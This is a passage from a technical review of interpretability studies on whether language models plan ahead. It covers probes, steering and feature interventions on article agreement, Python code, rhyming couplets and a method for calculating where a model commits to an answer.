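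Gemma 4 31B received the rules of a small map and chose between two routes. The probe's target was the second stop on the route not taken, and its input was the hidden state just before the model answered. Sion first planned to use the end of that route as the target. But in a pilot with 300 maps, the end always had the smallest reward printed in the prompt, so anyone could find it without following a path.

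Each map had a second version with a different unused route but the same best choice. The probe had to choose correctly among six candidates on both versions, so guessing would succeed on 1/36 of pairs, or 2.8%. Sion fixed the analysis in advance and opened the test data once. To pass, the probe had to beat all four baselines on 293 pairs.

| Predictor | What it uses | Right on both versions |
|---|---|---|
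| Main probe | Hidden state before the answer | 2.0% |
| Prompt average | Average of the prompt's token vectors | 0% |
| Shuffled labels | The same hidden state, with permuted answers in training | 2.0% |
| Text and choice | Seven features of the text, and the model's choice of A or B | 19.5% |
| Elimination | Probes for other stops, then a guess among those left over | About 2% |

The probe failed, beating only the prompt average. The follow-up work showed that this result was weak evidence about the model. The probe matched hidden states to representations of the stops' names taken out of context, and it couldn't even identify stops on the chosen route that the prompt mentioned explicitly. Because it failed this easy test, its results can't show that information that is harder to detect is missing.

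Sion then took each name's representation from where the model had read it in the prompt. The new probe was right on both versions about 69% of the time, but this result was no easier to interpret than the earlier failure, because there were only two stops at that depth, one on each route. A probe that identified the stop on the chosen route and picked the other one was right 82% of the time.

### Paired worlds and the limit of one half

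Sion solved this by building pairs of maps in which such clues can't help. Each route now forks, with one branch leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. On the unused route, stop B leads to the reward in the first map, and stop C leads to it in the second. The model's choice, the list of candidates and the representations of B and C are identical in both maps. The representations match because the rules that differ come later in the prompt, where they can't affect how the model reads the names.

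Now consider any predictor g that uses only these identical clues. It must give the same answer for both maps. Write [g = B] for 1 if that answer is B and 0 otherwise, and [g = C] likewise. Its accuracy over the pair is

½ ([g = B] + [g = C]) ≤ ½

because it can't answer both B and C. However clever the predictor is, it can't score above 0.5, so a probe that reliably does must be using something else. That something could still be the part of the prompt that differs. A score above 0.5 would rule out one family of shortcuts but wouldn't prove that the model had followed the unused route in advance.

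Sion had planned to count how often a probe was right on both maps in a pair, assuming that chance was 0.25. But if a probe always gives different answers for the two maps and matches them to the maps at random, it is either right on both or wrong on both, so chance is 0.5. In a simulation with nothing to detect, the original rule gave a false positive every time. Sion corrected this before collecting the new data by scoring each map separately.

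This time the probe passed its easy tests, identifying a stop on the chosen route from twelve candidates 89% of the time and the correct branch on that route 76% of the time. On the unused route it scored 0.521, which was not reliably above 0.5, though the error range of 0.480 to 0.557 means a small effect remains possible. The score rose to 0.703 when the differing rules came before the names, so that the names' representations could differ too. Prompt order alone can therefore affect whether a probe appears to detect a future the model doesn't use.

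The same idea could help settle the dispute over story animals. A researcher could look for pairs of stories where a text-only predictor predicts the same animal for both, say a duck, but the model writes about a duck in one and a frog in the other. The predictor can be right about at most half of these stories. If a probe trained on other stories did better, it would be reading information that the predictor doesn't capture. Swapping hidden states within each pair would then test whether the model uses that information.

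## Testing short-range planning with agreement and code

In the story-animal experiments, the words before the animal gave little sign of whether the model had already chosen one. The choice between "a" and "an" is better evidence because it depends on the first sound of a word the model hasn't written yet. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model can write "an accountant" or "a bookkeeper". Both nouns fit the description, so the description's meaning alone can't determine the article. If the noun affects the article, the model must already have some information about that particular word.

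The noun comes two tokens after "is", the shortest distance that Hanna and Ameisen count as latent planning. A test over such a short distance can't reveal much foresight, but it makes backward planning easy to check because only one word has to fit the target.

A correct article is weak evidence by itself that a model has planned the noun. "A" is far more common than "an", so a model can do well by always writing "a". It could also pick the article first and then find a noun to match. Researchers therefore need to use prompts that strongly suggest one noun and change the model's internal state to see what the article depends on.

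### Three agreement tasks

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on three kinds of agreement. The Spanish prompt in the table means "The sea animal with eight tentacles is", and the model must then choose between the masculine and feminine words for "the".

| Task | Example prompt | Expected continuation | Examples of each form | Success on the rarer form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
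| a/an | Someone who handles financial records is | an accountant | 353 "a", 105 "an" | Above 80% only from 14B |
| is/are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is 1 | 280 "are", 80 "is" | 100% from 8B |
| el/la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el pulpo | 223 "el", 188 "la" | Never above 60% |

A model that always wrote "a" would get 77% of the first task right, so the researchers scored each form separately. All the models did well on "a". The two smallest never wrote "an", the 4B and 8B models sometimes did, and only the 14B model did so reliably.

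Every model gave the right number of animals when the researchers supplied the correct verb, so the smaller models' failures weren't due to an inability to do the sums. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, the small models still gave the right number, producing text like "there are 1 dog". The larger models often changed the number to match the verb, tending to write "1" after "is".

Instruction tuning matters as well as size. Versions of the models without it were slightly better at "an" but much worse at "is". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the article task resembles ordinary training text, while instruction tuning emphasises mathematics.

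### From "accountant" to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen traced which transcoder features led the 14B model to output "an". At the word "is", features for accounting were already active. These features activated others that promote the word "accountant" or its opening letters, which in turn activated features that promote "an". The accounting features also respond to accounting in ordinary text, so they don't seem to be specialised for planning.

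The researchers then searched for such features automatically in every example. A feature qualified if it was active at "is" and promoted the expected noun, or if that noun appeared in five of the ten texts that activated it most. They switched these features off where a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one.

Switching the features off made "an" less likely, and multiplying them made it much more likely. As a control, the researchers did the same to equal numbers of randomly chosen features that were active at the same position. Switching those off occasionally did some harm, but multiplying them didn't help, so the improvement depended on which features they multiplied.

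Neither intervention had much effect on examples that called for "a", probably because "a" is the default and the model needs information about the noun only to choose "an" instead. So the evidence for planning covers less than a quarter of the examples in this task. In the rest, the model may have planned the noun, but its choice of "a" isn't evidence that it did.

Multiplying the features also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which often failed to write "an" on their own. These models had far fewer of the relevant features active when they failed than when they succeeded. They seem to have the connection from noun to article but not to activate the noun strongly or early enough to use that connection.

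In the Spanish task, by contrast, few planning features were active, and changing them had little effect. Those that were active often responded to the English word for the target, which has no grammatical gender and so can't by itself determine "el" or "la". Hanna and Ameisen point out that Qwen-3 is weaker in languages other than English and Chinese. Whatever the cause, a model that plans for agreement in one language may not do so in another.

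### Two simpler explanations

The accounting features might promote "an" directly because the two often occur together. There is some precedent for such a simple mechanism. In 2023, *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* identified a single neuron in GPT-2 Large that is crucial for predicting "an" and whose weights match the model's vector for that token. If accounting features affected the output as directly, the model could get the article right without any intermediate step.

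Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while freezing all the others, so that only direct effects remained. Switching the features off then did less harm, and multiplying them hurt as often as it helped. This is good evidence against a purely direct link, but it doesn't show that the intermediate step is sophisticated. A learned rule that vowel sounds call for "an" would be enough to explain the results.

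They also amplified the same features while the models continued simple stories. The models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. I find this less persuasive, because a story can just as well call for "the accountant" or "her accountant".

The second simple explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, so "an" is just its first piece. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is implausible for "there is 1 dog left", where models also seem to plan. The reply is only partly convincing. "Is 1" is an unlikely stock phrase, but a model that has computed how many dogs are left can make the verb agree with that quantity without preparing the numeral. To choose "an" before "accountant", by contrast, it needs information about how that particular word sounds.

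Another of their results is stronger evidence against the objection. When they supplied the wrong article, the best models still wrote the expected noun 30% to 40% of the time. If "an accountant" were a single stored unit, "a" should not lead to "accountant" so often.

Kim and Lee (2026) give the strongest reply in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, using words that no model had ever seen. They found a direction in the token vectors of three small models that separates words starting with a vowel sound from words starting with a consonant sound. They found it using words whose spelling matches their sound, but it also correctly classified nearly all of the exceptions, such as "hour" and "university".

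They then invented 500 token vectors, varied each one only along this direction, and had the models translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ...", with the invented word at the end. At the consonant end, the models nearly always wrote "a", and at the vowel end they mostly wrote "an". The models can't have memorized phrases containing words that didn't exist, so the experiment shows that they apply a general rule about sound. It doesn't test whether they can anticipate a word from its description, because the invented word was already in the prompt.

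To test anticipation, Kim and Lee used sentences from Wikipedia. They trained a map from the hidden state just before the article to the state from which the model predicts the following word. At the best layers, that word was among the map's top five predictions about 90% of the time. They then used the map to find the matching sound direction in the earlier state and moved that state along it. The article switched in 84% to 90% of cases at the best layers, and in 86% of cases in a 70-billion-parameter model. Similar experiments in French and Italian gave rates of 75% and 66%.

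These rates are for easy cases, since Kim and Lee kept only examples where the model's top predictions for both the article and the next word were correct. The intervention also worked only in the final layers, where the model may already be close to producing "an". A state that is about to produce "an" strongly predicts that a vowel sound will follow, so the direction they changed could represent the article as much as the noun. Repeating the experiment after removing whatever directly promotes "a" or "an" from that direction would help separate the two.

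### Steering towards a different answer

*What’s the plan?* tested the choice between "a" and "an" in 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers paired nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart" or "elephant" and "whale", and wrote 13 questions suggesting each noun. They then steered the models at a single position near the end of each new question, using the average difference between the hidden states for the two nouns' questions.

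In all 23 models, steering towards a noun shifted the articles in the predicted direction. If a question called for "an elephant" and the researchers steered towards "whale", the model wrote "an" less often and "a" more often. The nouns changed too, but when a question strongly suggested the original noun, steering produced the new noun much less often than questions that called for the new noun did. The researchers think the plan is probably spread over several positions and layers. Steering worked better on neutral questions such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

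This result is impressively broad, but each pair contained one noun that takes "a" and one that takes "an". The steering vector therefore includes any difference between preparing to write "a" and "an", as well as the difference between the nouns. It might change the article directly, and the model might then produce a noun that fits. Steering between two nouns that take the same article would show whether the vector can change the noun without changing the article.

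A smaller experiment in the same paper addresses this problem for verbs. Gemma 3 27B answered questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and began its answer with "Now there". On this question, steering towards an answer of one made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers typed "is" into the answer without steering, the model never wrote "1". The verb alone therefore didn't change the number, so the steering vector must have carried some information about the answer.

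The logic is sound, but the evidence comes from very few examples. Across the questions whose answer was three, steering produced "is" only 9.4% of the time. With ten test questions, the one about keys would account for nearly all of that. In the other direction, steering changed "is" to "are" in 53% of cases but never changed the number to "3", so the effect looks more like one on the verb alone. The control would also have given a different result in the larger Qwen-3 models, which tended to write "1" after a misplaced "is", so researchers need to run it on each model they test.

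### Searching for plans in code

Code offers longer distances, because an early bracket or comma may make sense only if a particular expression comes later. Nainani and colleagues looked for planning in Gemma-2-2B as it solved short Python exercises. They used sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct a layer's output from that output itself. With 26 layers, about 16,000 features per layer and 100 tokens, a prompt has some 42 million places to look (ten times the paper's own figure, which seems to be a slip). The researchers therefore began with the 20,000 to 30,000 that best explained the model's next token, and then searched in four steps:

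1. Keep the features that promote a token the model will write later, and group those that share a layer, a position and a target.
2. Suppress each group and let the model continue, to see whether the next token changes and the later one disappears.
3. In the groups that pass, work backwards to find the earliest feature that has this effect.
4. Test the remaining features just before the later token, and label those that matter only there as improvisation.

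In one exercise, the model had to sort pairs by their second value. It wrote `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`, where `1` means the second item because Python counts from zero. A group of features at the word "sorted" promoted "1", which came 11 tokens later. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed these features, the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma after `marks`, and the code no longer passed its tests. The researchers conclude that the model wrote the comma because it was planning to write "1".

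That reading is reasonable, since the comma has little purpose unless a sorting rule follows. But closing the bracket is enough to remove "1", just as a changed opening can remove a couplet's rhyme. A better test would keep the comma, suppress the same features and check whether the model then sorts by the wrong item.

A second case is much weaker. Asked for the nth tetrahedral number, the model wrote the formula `(n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) // 6`. The search traced a plan for the "2" back to the word "find" in the instructions, more than 160 tokens earlier. At that point, the model had read only that it was an expert programmer who should "write a function to find" something, so it could not have been planning a formula for tetrahedral numbers. Suppressing the feature made the model write a different, incorrect function, but this must be a side effect of disturbing some more general information.

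The paper is also inconsistent about which features the researchers suppressed in this case. The main text lists features for "2", but the appendix lists features for "1", which already appears earlier in the code. If the appendix is right, the researchers should have classified the example as "can't say" by their own rule.

That label also covers cases where suppression breaks the output entirely. For example, suppressing features for a minus sign made the model write repeated lines of quotation marks, and suppressing features for an opening bracket made it repeat "the". In both cases, the later token disappeared along with the rest of the normal output.

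Nainani and colleagues examined 60 exercises that the instruction-tuned model had solved. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, leaving 36 unclassified. They found no clear rule for when the model plans and when it improvises, and it could switch between the two within one exercise, even from one token to the next. I wouldn't use these numbers to estimate how often the model plans, because most of the exercises are unclassified and at least one of the 13 planning cases is doubtful.

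The version of the model without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. If its six failures were distributed at random among the 24 exercises, all six would be in the planning group only about once in 80 tries. So the two groups probably differ, although the planning exercises may simply be harder.

The researchers found signs of planning in this version too, but sometimes for the wrong output. On the tetrahedral exercise, the model had features promoting a minus sign as well as "2", and it wrote an incorrect formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct one. They conclude that instruction tuning improves a model's choice of target more than it creates the ability to plan.

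## Testing longer planning with rhyming couplets

In the Python exercises, it was often unclear which later token, if any, the model was planning for at an early comma or bracket. A rhyming couplet is a clearer test because the target comes at the end of the second line and has to rhyme with the end of the first. Apart from that, the model can write almost anything.

Lindsey and colleagues' experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku made the rhyming couplet the main test case for latent planning. Researchers have since used couplets to test a wide range of open models. Their results range from planning in every model tested, even at 1 billion parameters, to very little planning in a 14-billion-parameter model. Studies with conflicting results tested some of the same models, so much of the disagreement must come from differences in how they tested for planning.

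### How Haiku arrived at "rabbit"

Anthropic reports that its researchers expected to find two parallel paths, one making the last word fit the couplet's meaning and one making it rhyme. They traced the causes of "rabbit" back through their transcoder's features and found that an important part of the path ran through the line break. Features at the end of "grab it" responded to its sound. These activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, which activated features at "starving" that promote "rabbit" as the next word.

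When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. They also injected the "rabbit" or "green" feature into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended in the matching word 70% of the time. In one published example, the "rabbit" feature produced a line ending in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

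The switch from "rabbit" to "habit" is especially informative because both words rhyme with "grab it", so looking back for the right sound would not explain why the model chose one over the other. The "rabbit" features also affected earlier words in the line. They activated features for comparisons, which promoted "like" three words before the end. Suppressing the "rabbit" features replaced the comparison with a phrase that suits "habit". These results meet both conditions that Hanna and Ameisen later set for latent planning.

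The researchers also tried the combined intervention, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" while injecting "green", at one token after another. It changed the ending only at the line break, even though one would expect pushing the model towards "green" to be easiest just before the last word. The likely explanation is that these features represent a word without directly making the model write it, and that other features do that later.

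The position test used one poem, and the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed some plans or Haiku doesn't always plan. Jacopin adds that the study gives no steering strengths or baseline probabilities. Haiku's weights are private, so other groups have had to look for the same mechanism in other models.

### Is the line break special in other models?

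Ma and Rui looked for rhyme planning in three model families, with sizes up to 70 billion parameters. They had each model finish 1,200 couplets and trained probes to predict the rhyme from hidden states at different positions. If information about the rhyme simply built up as the line went on, the probes should do better at later words, which are closer to the rhyme. In the larger models, the probes did worse at those words than at the line break. The gap in probe performance between the line break and the first word of the second line grew from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 0.38 in the largest. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the gap was clearly above zero only in the largest model of each family.

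Ma and Rui point out that a good score at the line break may mean only that the hidden state there encodes the sound of the rhyme word just before it.

The researchers swapped hidden states between prompts, using five pairs of first lines that ended in words with similar meanings but different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear". The prompts also included the start of the second line, such as "and hoped that". After a successful swap from "fright" to "fear", the model finished the line with "someone would appear". The table gives the share of lines that ended in the new rhyme when the researchers swapped the hidden states from every layer at one position.

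| Model | Swap at the rhyme word | Swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Swapping the hidden states at the line break redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3 27B. The original rhyme word was still in the text with its hidden states unchanged, so the model can't have been relying only on that word. In single-layer swaps, the rhyme word mattered in the early layers, and the effect shifted to the line break at around layer 30. The best single layer at the line break redirected 63% of lines, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. That interval is rough because it comes from resampling only five pairs, whose individual results ranged from 40% to 90%. A steering experiment with ten rhyme sounds and many more prompts found the same shift, with success rates of 85% to 95%.

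Five attention heads carry most of this information from the rhyme word to the line break. Swapping the output of any one of them had no measurable effect, and swapping the top three had almost none, but swapping all five redirected 46% of lines. In a stricter test, Ma and Rui changed only the rhyme word, recorded what the five heads then passed to the line break, and inserted only that output into an otherwise normal run. This redirected 57% of lines, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state. Random sets of heads had no effect.

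Model size alone can't explain where the line break is important. *What's the plan?* found strong effects there in Gemma2 9B as well as Gemma3 27B, and Gemma2 9B is smaller than the Gemma-3 12B in the table and comes from an earlier generation. Perhaps the training data or training method also matters. The paper also found a feature in Gemma2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". It is also active at the line break after such a word, but only after the first line of a couplet, when a rhyme is still due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active at the line break, which fits the failure of steering there.

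In smaller models, the line break seems to have even less influence on the rhyme. Jacopin tested four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting a feature for "around" at the line break made that word start the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but the effect lasted only one token. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", still ended in the rhyme the poem called for.

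This doesn't rule out a plan, because Jacopin may have used the wrong features to change one. Jacopin selected features for the words they directly promote, and such features push a model to write a word immediately. Lindsey and colleagues had traced a rhyme backwards, but no suitable tool existed for doing that through these transcoders.

In a further experiment that didn't use features, Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line and swapped their entire hidden states at the following line break, in every layer. The fourth line used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the swap. The experiment could have detected a rate of about 1.4%, so an effect like the one in Gemma-3 27B would have been obvious. The two hidden states did differ, so the line break held some information about the rhyme word that the model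 didn't use for the rhyme.

The same study shows that a rhyme count can easily mislead when the injected word appears in the line itself. Injecting "around" raised the number of lines ending in its rhyme sound from 21 to 38, but nearly all the steered lines contained "around", and some simply repeated it or rhymed with it. Among lines without the word, the count fell from 17 to 0. This drop is too little evidence for Jacopin's inference that steering removed rhymes the model would otherwise have produced, because only 17 of the 720 steered lines lacked "around", and at the original rate fewer than one of them would have had the rhyme.

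### Changing the rhyme word: a plan or the context?

Everything looks different if researchers intervene one position earlier, at the last word of the first line. In *What’s the plan?*, the researchers wrote 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme sounds with the help of another model. They used 85 to compute steering vectors and 20 for testing. To steer from one sound to another, they calculated

s = 1.5 × (average hidden state for the new sound − average hidden state for the old sound)

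and added s at a single position and layer. After a first line ending in "wing", for instance, Gemma2 9B normally ended the couplet with "where true joy will sing". Steered towards the sound of "night", it wrote "bathed in a golden light".

Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models. In most of them, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the correct rhyme. Results were clearly weaker only in a few models that rhymed badly even without steering. The researchers concluded that implicit planning is universal and starts at 1 billion parameters.

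Hanna and Ameisen made a similar change in Qwen-3 models, using 985 first lines on 43 topics. At the end of the first line, they suppressed features for the original rhyme sound and amplified features from a couplet with a different rhyme sound. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a substantial effect, since the 14B model's normal success rate was only about 60%.

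But changing the hidden state at the rhyme word is much like editing the prompt, so a model with no plan could react the same way. The two seem even more alike in *What's the plan?*, where last-word steering typically worked best in lower layers, because the hidden state there is still close to a representation of the word itself.

Moving to the line break doesn't completely solve this problem. The five heads in Gemma-3 27B might copy only the sound of "fright" to the line break, where the model can retrieve it later, without the model having chosen a rhyme yet. To show that it has, researchers need to change which word the model picks among words that rhyme equally well, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "rabbit" and "habit".

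*What's the plan?* tried this with "night" and "light", steering at the line break after a first line that ended in "tight". Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. The test used only one prompt, and the steering vector could have carried a general theme of darkness or brightness. Even so, the result is better evidence that Gemma3 27B plans a specific word than any change of rhyme sound would be.

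### When the model fetches the rhyme

The Qwen-3 circuits described by Hanna and Ameisen support the idea that models look back for the rhyme late in the second line. A model does little to prepare the rhyme when it begins that line. Near the end of the line, features that detect an approaching line ending become active and direct attention to the end of the first line. This attention carries the rhyme sound forward, and the sound then influences the last word.

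They tested this account by amplifying, early in the second line, the features for an approaching line ending. All but the smallest model then rhymed more than two tokens sooner than usual. Some rhymed more than once, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". The researchers also suppressed the same features in couplets where every line had originally rhymed. In all but the smallest model, fewer than 20% of lines still rhymed. Redirecting the attention of just five heads also reduced rhyming, but by less.

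Gemma2 9B shows a similar pattern. *What's the plan?* finds that the two heads that carry most of its rhyme information attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line. But they significantly affect the next word only at certain points, usually towards the end of the second line.

Nainani and colleagues found no sign that Gemma-2-2B planned its rhyme in advance. Given the carrot line, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They found no planning features at any word before "habit", so they examined the roughly 26,000 features that best explained that word. One group responded to speech sounds and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab". The two groups apparently combined at the last step to produce a word that both rhymed and fitted the theme, which is close to what Lindsey and colleagues had expected of Haiku. However, this is one couplet, and a search for exact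 tokens could have missed an early preference for the sound.

Late retrieval can be compatible with planning. A model could look back at "grab it" before every word of the second line, work out a rhyme each time and choose each word to suit it. The rhyme would then shape the line from the start, even though the model never stored a plan at the line break. For a planning horizon, how early the information begins to affect the words matters more than where the model keeps it.

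### Do the words in between lead up to the rhyme?

Two groups tested this directly and got opposite answers. In *What's the plan?*, the researchers removed the first line and the final word, then had the model fill in the blank. In all 23 models, lines written for a particular rhyme produced that rhyme more often than the average for the other nine rhyme sounds. Lines written while the model was steered toward a new rhyme did nearly as well at producing the new one. The researchers count this as successful backward planning.

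Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and took two versions of the second, one written normally and one written under steering. They removed the last word of each version and had the model finish both while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the altered line gave it no advantage. Steering did change the wording, and in the 8B and 14B models it made the second line depart from the original sooner than random sampling did. But the new words didn't seem to suit the new rhyme any better.

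These results can both be right, because one test measures whether the words leading up to the rhyme contain a hint of its sound, while the other measures whether the model still needs that hint when it can see the first line. With the first line removed, the model has only the remaining words to use, so even a slight hint in them can show up in the results. With the first line present, the model can get the sound directly from it, and a helpful lead-up may add nothing, especially while the researchers are multiplying the features for that sound by seven.

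Hanna and Ameisen also ran their comparison without steering at the last word. The models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time after a line written under steering, compared with almost 100% after the original line. This gap may not mean that the altered words made the old rhyme harder to reach. The researchers had picked couplets in which the model rhymed, and the model always took its most probable token, so it was practically bound to repeat its own rhyme after the original line. A fairer comparison would use a second ordinary line for the same couplet, sampled without steering.

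In the test with the first line removed, a shared theme can look like planning for a rhyme, because rhyming words such as "night", "light" and "bright" are often related in meaning. A first line that ends in "night" is likely to be about darkness, and a second line on the same subject may well suggest "light" even if the model did not plan the rhyme. Comparing this with unrelated rhyme sounds doesn't remove the problem. Steering doesn't remove it either, because the vector is an average over lines with those same words and may carry their meanings too.

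Removing only one word also gives little evidence of how far ahead the model chose the rhyme. "Bathed in a golden" strongly suggests "light", but "golden" alone could explain that, and the model may have chosen the rhyme just before writing it. In four couplets analysed in Gemma2 9B, the steered and unsteered endings began to differ two to five words before the end. For example, "enduring every trick" became "enduring sun and rain" after an identical opening.

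The results would be consistent if most of these models start preparing a rhyme only a few words before it. Hanna and Ameisen found signs of this in a small minority of couplets. A feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night", so it may have helped produce the words "in the". A model that prepares this late would often pass a test that removes only the last word, even though it had no plan when it began the line. Haiku used "like" to set up "rabbit" over a similar distance, but the features responsible were already active at the line break.

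### An experiment that could decide

The best next step would combine the two kinds of experiment. Ma and Rui's pairs of near-synonyms change the sound of a rhyme while keeping its meaning nearly the same. Researchers could swap hidden states between such first lines and have the model write the whole second line, including its opening. They could then remove the first line, keep only the first j words of the second, and sample many endings. The measure would be

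G(j) = P(new rhyme | first j words written with the swap) − P(new rhyme | first j words written without it)

If G is above zero after one or two words, the model was preparing for the rhyme from near the start of the line. If G rises only for the last few words, the model prepares a short phrase. If G stays at zero until the rhyme, the model improvises the rhyme. Researchers would have to group lines by length, because the fourth word may be second to last in one line and in the middle of another.

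As a control, researchers could repeat the swap while asking for a second line that doesn't rhyme. "Fright" and "fear" are not perfect synonyms, and any difference that remains must come from their meanings or other associations.

G measures what can be inferred from the words, so it could miss a choice that exists only in hidden states. To detect such a choice, the researchers could let the model use the swapped states while it writes the first j words, then restore the original ones. If the line still ends in the new rhyme, information about that rhyme must be in those j words or in the hidden states computed while writing them. Running the same words through the model without the swap would show how much the words alone explain. The rest would have to come from the hidden states at those words.

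This would also help show whether Gemma-3 27B normally relies on the line break or only responds to it when someone inserts a new state there, which Ma and Rui leave open. Blocking only the line break can't settle this, because the model can use the rhyme word instead. But in the blocking tests in *What's the plan?*, the model's lines led up to the rhyme most reliably when it could attend to both the line break and the rhyme word, which suggests it normally uses both.

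Jacopin proposes instead to look first for the smallest model that reproduces everything seen in Haiku, including the features at the line break. That would help explain how the mechanism develops, but it wouldn't by itself show how far ahead the other models plan, since they might prepare a rhyme without using the line break.

### A later result in a larger model

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) returned to the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer Anthropic model. They trained one copy of the model to describe a hidden state in ordinary language and another to reconstruct the state from the description. The description of the hidden state at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

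These descriptions alone are weak evidence of planning, because the model that writes them can also write couplets. If a hidden state encodes only the idea of a carrot and the sound of "grab it", the describing model might come up with "rabbit" by itself, as a powerful probe might. The descriptions also include invented details.

The researchers therefore edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into hidden states and used the difference to steer Opus 4.6 at the line break. The model wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". When the steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings and appeared about equally often, although neither rhymes with "grab it".

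Steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that mentioned "a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that they may have steered at the wrong layer, that the plan may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be imperfect. The prompt is also a problem because Anthropic published this couplet with its ending in March 2025, so Opus 4.6 may have memorized "rabbit" during training.

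The result makes it more likely that the line break matters in large Claude models generally, and it again involves particular words as well as a rhyme sound. But it comes from one couplet, and the edit also replaced the carrots with cheese, so some of the change may reflect a new subject rather than a new plan for the ending. A much stronger test would repeat the experiment on unpublished couplets, with edits that swap one valid rhyme for another.

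### From couplets to ordinary prose

Tests with couplets can show that a model is able to choose earlier words to fit a later one, but not how often it does so in other text. Most sentences don't have to end in a particular sound, and nothing in the first half of a paragraph indicates exactly where an important word must come. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes lost any measurable advantage by eight tokens ahead, roughly the distance from the line break to the rhyme in their couplets.

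While the models continued simple children's stories, Hanna and Ameisen amplified the features that had seemed to prepare short phrases in couplets. Amplifying the "night" feature changed "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". The "dream" feature often led to "recurring dream" or "American dream". Larger models adapted the preceding words more often, but even in the 14B model, only about 10% of outputs contained the target word, made sense and led up to the word properly. The researchers suggest that the features may work by promoting common phrases that end in the target word. If so, the horizon is two or three tokens, and the model needs only to have learned which words usually go together.

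Amplifying a feature shows what a model can do when pushed towards a word, but not that the model would have chosen a target in that story by itself.

Couplets also limit how long a planning horizon researchers can measure. The second line is usually about eight tokens long, so a horizon measured from the line break can't be much longer than that, even if the model can plan a whole paragraph. A poem whose first line rhymes with its third or fourth would allow longer distances, although the model could still refer back to the first rhyme word in the text. In prose, the later content may be a conclusion or a plot turn that no single earlier word predicts, so the model has less to refer back to and researchers have no obvious place to intervene.

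## Calculating the point of commitment from a model's continuations

A researcher can stop a language model partway through a response and use the model's probabilities to calculate which ending is most likely, without a probe or access to hidden states. The method also works in ordinary prose, provided the researcher can specify which endings count as the same outcome.

A researcher can calculate the point of commitment either by scoring each answer as if the model had to give it immediately, or by letting the model continue writing many times and counting how often it reaches each answer. On some questions, the two methods place the point of commitment at positions separated by most of the length of the response.

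### Scoring each answer

Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to fill in five lines: two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". At each token before the verdict, they calculated how likely the model was to write each verdict line next.

The log-probability of a phrase y is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

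S(y) = Σ log p(yₜ | the text so far, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

If several phrases count as the same answer, the researcher adds up their probabilities before taking the logarithm. For a yes-or-no question, the log-odds are

δ = S(yes) − S(no)

Halfway through the first sum, neither verdict is at all likely to come next. Suppose the model gives "Verdict: yes" a probability of 0.0003 and "Verdict: no" a probability of 0.00004. Only the ratio matters. It is 7.5, and its natural logarithm is about 2. If we consider just these two answers, the probability of "yes" is

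P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−δ))

which is about 88% when δ is 2. When δ is zero, the model favours neither answer.

The result depends on the phrases the researcher picks, and longer phrases tend to score lower because they have more tokens. When Zhang and colleagues rescored some responses using only the answer words, the favoured answer stayed the same at 89% to 100% of positions, depending on the task. This is good agreement, but δ still measures a preference between particular phrases.

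### From log-odds to a lead

The answer onset is the first token at which a parser, a simple program that searches the text, can identify the model's answer. The commitment point is where δ, the log-odds, first favours the eventual answer by at least the threshold and then keeps the same sign until the onset. The lead is the span from the commitment point to the onset.

Here are two invented responses that both end in "yes", with an onset at token 43 and a threshold of 2.

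| Token | Log-odds, response A | P(yes) | Log-odds, response B | P(yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.8 | 31% | −0.8 | 31% |
| 24 | 2.6 | 93% | 2.6 | 93% |
| 30 | 1.1 | 75% | −0.4 | 40% |
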